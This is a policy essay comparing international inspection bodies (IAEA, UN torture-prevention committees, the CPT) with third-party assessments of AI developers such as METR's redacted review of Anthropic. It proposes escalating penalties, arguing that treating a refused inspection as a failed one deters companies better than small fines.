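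In 1994, North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze, but the deal postponed the special inspection until much of the work on the reactors was complete, a point the project never reached. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The IAEA never inspected the two waste sites. The refusal did alert other governments to the problem, and the freeze they negotiated stopped plutonium production for eight years.

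The UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture (SPT) arrived in Australia on 16 October 2022 for a 12-day visit. New South Wales refused it entry to all of the state's places of detention, and Queensland kept it out of inpatient mental health units. The SPT suspended the visit on 23 October and asked the federal government for assurances that it would have full access to places of detention if it returned. It did not receive them, and it terminated the visit on 20 February 2023. It had terminated a visit only once before, in Rwanda.

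The federal government had joined the treaty and generally cooperated, but the two states ran the buildings, much as other companies run the data centres that AI developers rent.

Iran's restrictions began after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors left the country in early July. They later returned to undamaged sites but had still not visited the bombed ones by 19 November 2026, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). In the previous quarter they had inspected only the Bushehr power plant. Nobody outside Iran could say what had happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade.

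Iran blames the attackers, and its ambassador argued that holding Iran responsible would reverse cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. After a second war began in February 2026, Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack. It also reaffirmed its "firm commitment" to resume safeguards once conditions allowed, according to The New Indian Express' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). The four Western powers at the IAEA Board replied that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, saw no technical obstacle to inspections.

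In October, Grossi brought the Security Council his demand for immediate access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). By 13 November, the IAEA was encouraging Iran to take "incremental steps" (quoted in Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). This softer request reflects how few options the agency has left.

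| Refusal | What the body did | What else it could do |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1993 | Reported it to the Security Council | Cut technical aid, as the Board did in 1994 |
| Australia, 2022 | Suspended the visit, then ended it | Ask the UN Committee against Torture to make a public statement |
| Iran, since 2025 | Demanded access at the Board and the Security Council | Report Iran again or suspend its privileges as an IAEA member |

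The Security Council can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto new ones. UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025, and 14 months later inspectors were still waiting for access.

Delaying inspectors' access also does lasting damage. Inspectors who return to Iran's bombed sites will have to work out what happened to the uranium while they were away. At an AI developer, a gap of a few days could be just as harmful, so a penalty that depends on months of diplomacy would come too late.

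### The CPT's bargain

The CPT's treaty gives a government control over publication in return for almost unlimited access. At the end of a visit, the delegation tells officials its most urgent concerns. According to Kriebaum, the committee usually wants a reply to these within three months. It then sends a full report of findings, recommendations and requests for information, and the government responds in writing.

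A government that does not reply adequately to the urgent concerns breaches its duty to cooperate, and the committee can send another delegation or return to the same prison to see whether anything has changed. All of this can happen without the report being published.

Although the visit is confidential, the Council of Europe issues a press release soon afterwards that lists every place the delegation visited. If the government agrees to publication, the committee publishes its whole report with the government's comments. The government can dispute a finding but cannot remove the evidence for it. The committee leaves out personal data unless the person concerned agrees to its publication.

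This arrangement lets officials fix a problem before it embarrasses them, but it also lets them hide one they choose not to fix. The committee therefore needs a way to make problems public without their consent.

### Turkey

The committee visited Turkey in September 1990 and again in autumn 1991. Detainees said police had hung them by the arms, given them electric shocks and beaten the soles of their feet. Doctors on the delegations found injuries consistent with many of these accounts. The committee sent its recommendations to the government in confidence.

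In November and December 1992, on the European Committee for the Prevention of Torture's third visit to Turkey, delegates searched police headquarters in Ankara and Diyarbakır. In an interrogation room in Ankara, they found a low bed with eight straps. It matched detainees' descriptions of a bed that officers tied them to for electric shocks, and the police had no credible explanation for it. In Diyarbakır, the delegates found equipment for hanging people by the arms, ready for use. On 15 December 1992, the committee issued its first public statement, which called torture in Turkish police custody widespread.

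Turkey's parliament had passed new protections for detainees that November, but they did not cover people suspected of crimes against state security, who were at particular risk. In September 1996, delegates again found equipment for suspending people, this time at police headquarters in Istanbul, and an instrument adapted in a way that would help give electric shocks. The committee issued a second statement that December.

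In 1997, Turkey shortened the time that police could hold security suspects, and in 1999 it allowed the committee to publish a report for the first time. Turkey became a candidate for European Union membership later that year and passed further reforms. By 2004, the committee was finding that ill-treatment by the police had declined.

The improvement therefore took more than a decade. The first statement did not end the torture, since delegates found similar equipment four years later. But it put the findings on record for other governments, and that record mattered more once Turkey wanted something from those governments. An AI inspectorate's public statement would likewise have the most effect on a developer that needed a licence, a government contract or new investors.

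### Publication and results today

The CPT notes that most states have chosen to publish its reports on them, and at least ten have agreed to automatic publication. Russia kept most of its reports secret, so the published reports on European prisons leave out much of what the committee found in one of its largest member states.

By the end of 2024, the committee had made only 11 public statements in 35 years, about six countries: Turkey, Russia, Greece, Bulgaria, Belgium and Azerbaijan. The statement on Azerbaijan, in July 2024, followed a persistent refusal to cooperate. Using public statements too often could make governments less willing to accept visits, but governments may not worry about a penalty that is almost never used.

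The committee does not publish a running count of how many of its recommendations states carry out, so the evidence comes mostly from individual cases. Belgium is an encouraging case. The committee had complained for years that strikes by prison staff left inmates locked in their cells without proper care. It made a public statement in July 2017, and Belgium passed a law in 2019 requiring a minimum service during strikes. Bulgaria is less encouraging, because the committee had to make a second statement in 2021, six years after its first.

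When the prisons inspectorate for England and Wales returns to a prison, it checks whether its earlier recommendations have been carried out. In its 2016–17 annual report, it found that prisons had fully achieved fewer recommendations than they had failed to achieve. Most of these inspections were unannounced and their reports were published, so surprise and publicity were not enough to ensure that prisons acted. Under a procedure now in place for the worst prisons, the chief inspector writes publicly to the justice secretary, who must publish a plan within 28 days.

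Giving a named person a deadline makes it easier to see who failed to act. Charnock and colleagues similarly recommend that AI developers make a named senior employee accountable for the response and publish which recommendations they accept and how they plan to carry them out. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board of directors and, if that failed, to the government.

### What METR could publish about Anthropic

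In November 2026, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment at the company for 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews.

Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, but the redactions removed most of the key evidence behind them. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

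METR could still report its main estimate, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Readers could not see some of the key measurements, the estimates of how fast training methods were improving, or the details of what might slow progress.

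METR could also disagree with the company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had told the public that AI was not yet speeding up its research "by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

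Outsiders would probably not have learned of that difference if Anthropic could have vetoed the assessment. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. That disclosure is close to a finding that a company refused access, although METR had no power to insist on the check.

The redactions still had a serious drawback because researchers have few agreed ways to measure these risks. Cotra (2026) warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on evaluators' opaque judgement. A reader without training can understand why a bed with straps is in an interrogation room, but much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

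The dispute soon reached the British parliament. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and technology, asked Anthropic for the full text. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in a letter of 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted the case for keeping commercial secrets out of print, but argued that the company could still show them to his committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

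Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but thought them acceptable in exchange for the report. He also backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would make disclosure a legal duty.

| | CPT | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether to publish | The government | METR |
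| What the inspected party can remove | Nothing; it can add comments | Any non-public information |
| What the public learns without consent | Which places the delegation visited | That the company made redactions, and whether they mattered |
| Response to non-cooperation | Public statement | METR can describe the limits on its work |

Under METR's terms, the public gets conclusions sooner, and a company cannot suppress an entire assessment. The CPT's terms produce a better report when the government agrees to publish it, because readers see all the evidence. METR is also in a weaker position in a dispute. It acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, whereas a European government cannot deny the CPT access without breaking or leaving the treaty.

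An AI inspectorate could give its full report to a government regulator and let a small committee of legislators read it in a secure room. The public would get a version within, say, 60 days. The company could ask for redactions to protect security or trade secrets, but an official outside both the company and the inspectorate would decide. Charnock and colleagues would similarly give companies only a narrow right to redact, and would have evaluators state whether a redaction affects their conclusions.

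### A ladder of responses

If a developer refuses access, the inspectorate should first establish what the developer refused. Inspectors should record a disagreement over one file on the list of withheld items that both sides sign. If guards keep the team outside, or engineers disable its accounts, the inspectors should record the time, the reason and the decision-maker's name. The developer would get a copy within an hour and could correct any mistake.

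If the refusal continued, the inspectorate would make a public statement the next day, then impose a fine, and finally halt a release or a training run. Some of these steps already exist.

| Response | Who could do it in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Finding that the company refused access | Evaluators whose contracts allow it; the European Commission, if a provider ignores a formal request |
| Public statement | The same bodies; government institutes that test models by agreement |
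| Fine | The European Commission, under the AI Act |
| Halt to a release | The European Commission, within the EU |
| Halt to a training run | Nobody under a law written for the purpose, except the developer itself |

Evaluators under contract can at least report what they could not see. But when testing is voluntary, companies can decline it without breaking any law. According to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026), Anthropic did not submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing in September 2026. News coverage was the main consequence. Within three months, the institute was testing a pre-release version of another Anthropic model, although this may have been unrelated to the coverage.

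The Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. It cannot fine a provider for keeping officials out of its offices, because they have no right to enter. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This could keep the model off the European market while its developer kept using it in California.

California and New York can seek penalties of $1 million or more from developers that break their transparency laws but, like the Commission, they cannot fine a company for turning inspectors away. If Congress authorized inspection warrants, a judge could hold a company in contempt for defying one and jail the people responsible until they complied. Executives might worry more about jail than about a fine their employer would pay.

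A developer can pause a training run by saving a checkpoint and resume it later, though the idle chips could cost it millions of dollars a day. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training in 2026 to improve safety. The FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, would let the US Commerce Secretary suspend dangerous development.

### Why a small fine is worthless

A company that is thinking only about money will compare the cost of refusing with the cost of letting inspectors in. Let *p* be the probability that inspectors would find a serious violation, *L* the company's loss if they did, and *F* the fine for refusing. If a refusal has no other consequence, it is cheaper whenever

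*F* < *pL*

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in yearly turnover has secretly broken a rule. If inspectors find out, the regulator will block its next release for six months, which will cost it $2 billion. The developer thinks inspectors have a 30% chance of finding out if it lets them in, so doing so has an expected cost of $600 million. It could instead refuse them entry for 90 days, destroy the evidence in that time and then let them in.

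| Penalty for refusing | Cost of a 90-day refusal | Expected saving from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000 a day, as in the American nuclear inspection law | $2.25 million | About $598 million |
| 0.15% of turnover, like the fine on International Flavors & Fragrances | $30 million | $570 million |
| $1 million a day, the FRONTIER Act's maximum for one violation | $90 million | $510 million |
| 1% of turnover, the EU's maximum for obstructing a dawn raid | $200 million | $400 million |
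| 3% of turnover, the AI Act's maximum | $600 million | None |

Even the highest fine in the table only makes refusing as expensive as letting inspectors in. If the evidence were easier to find and *p* rose to 80%, letting inspectors in would have an expected cost of $1.6 billion, and refusing would save $1 billion despite the maximum fine. A developer with nothing to hide would have little reason to pay any fine, so a small one would persuade the companies that inspectors least need to visit.

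Daily fines have a further weakness, because a company may need only an hour to delete what it wants to hide. At $1 million a day, refusing entry for that hour would cost it at most $1 million. EU competition law also allows daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company submits to an inspection. For this developer, that would be about $2.7 million a day, which is still very little if it plans to admit the inspectors the next day. Halting the release only while the refusal lasts would fail for the same reason.

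A better rule would treat a refused inspection as a failed one. Suppose that a refusal led to the loss *L* with probability *s*, in addition to the fine. Refusing would then be cheaper only if

*F* + *sL* < *pL*

If a refusal always brought the same six-month block as a proven violation, *s* would be 1. Refusing would then cost at least $2 billion, and no company could save money by doing it, whatever the size of the fine.

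Since 2012, American drug law has treated a drug as adulterated, and so illegal to sell, if its maker delays, denies or limits an FDA inspection. The FDA does not have to prove that anything is wrong with the drug.

Such a severe rule needs safeguards, because a guard might turn inspectors away by mistake, or a real fire might keep them out. A judge could hear the company within 48 hours and lift the block if the company had a valid reason for the delay and had preserved its records. The company should have to prove both, because it controls access to the building and the logs, and inspectors who never got inside could not prove otherwise.
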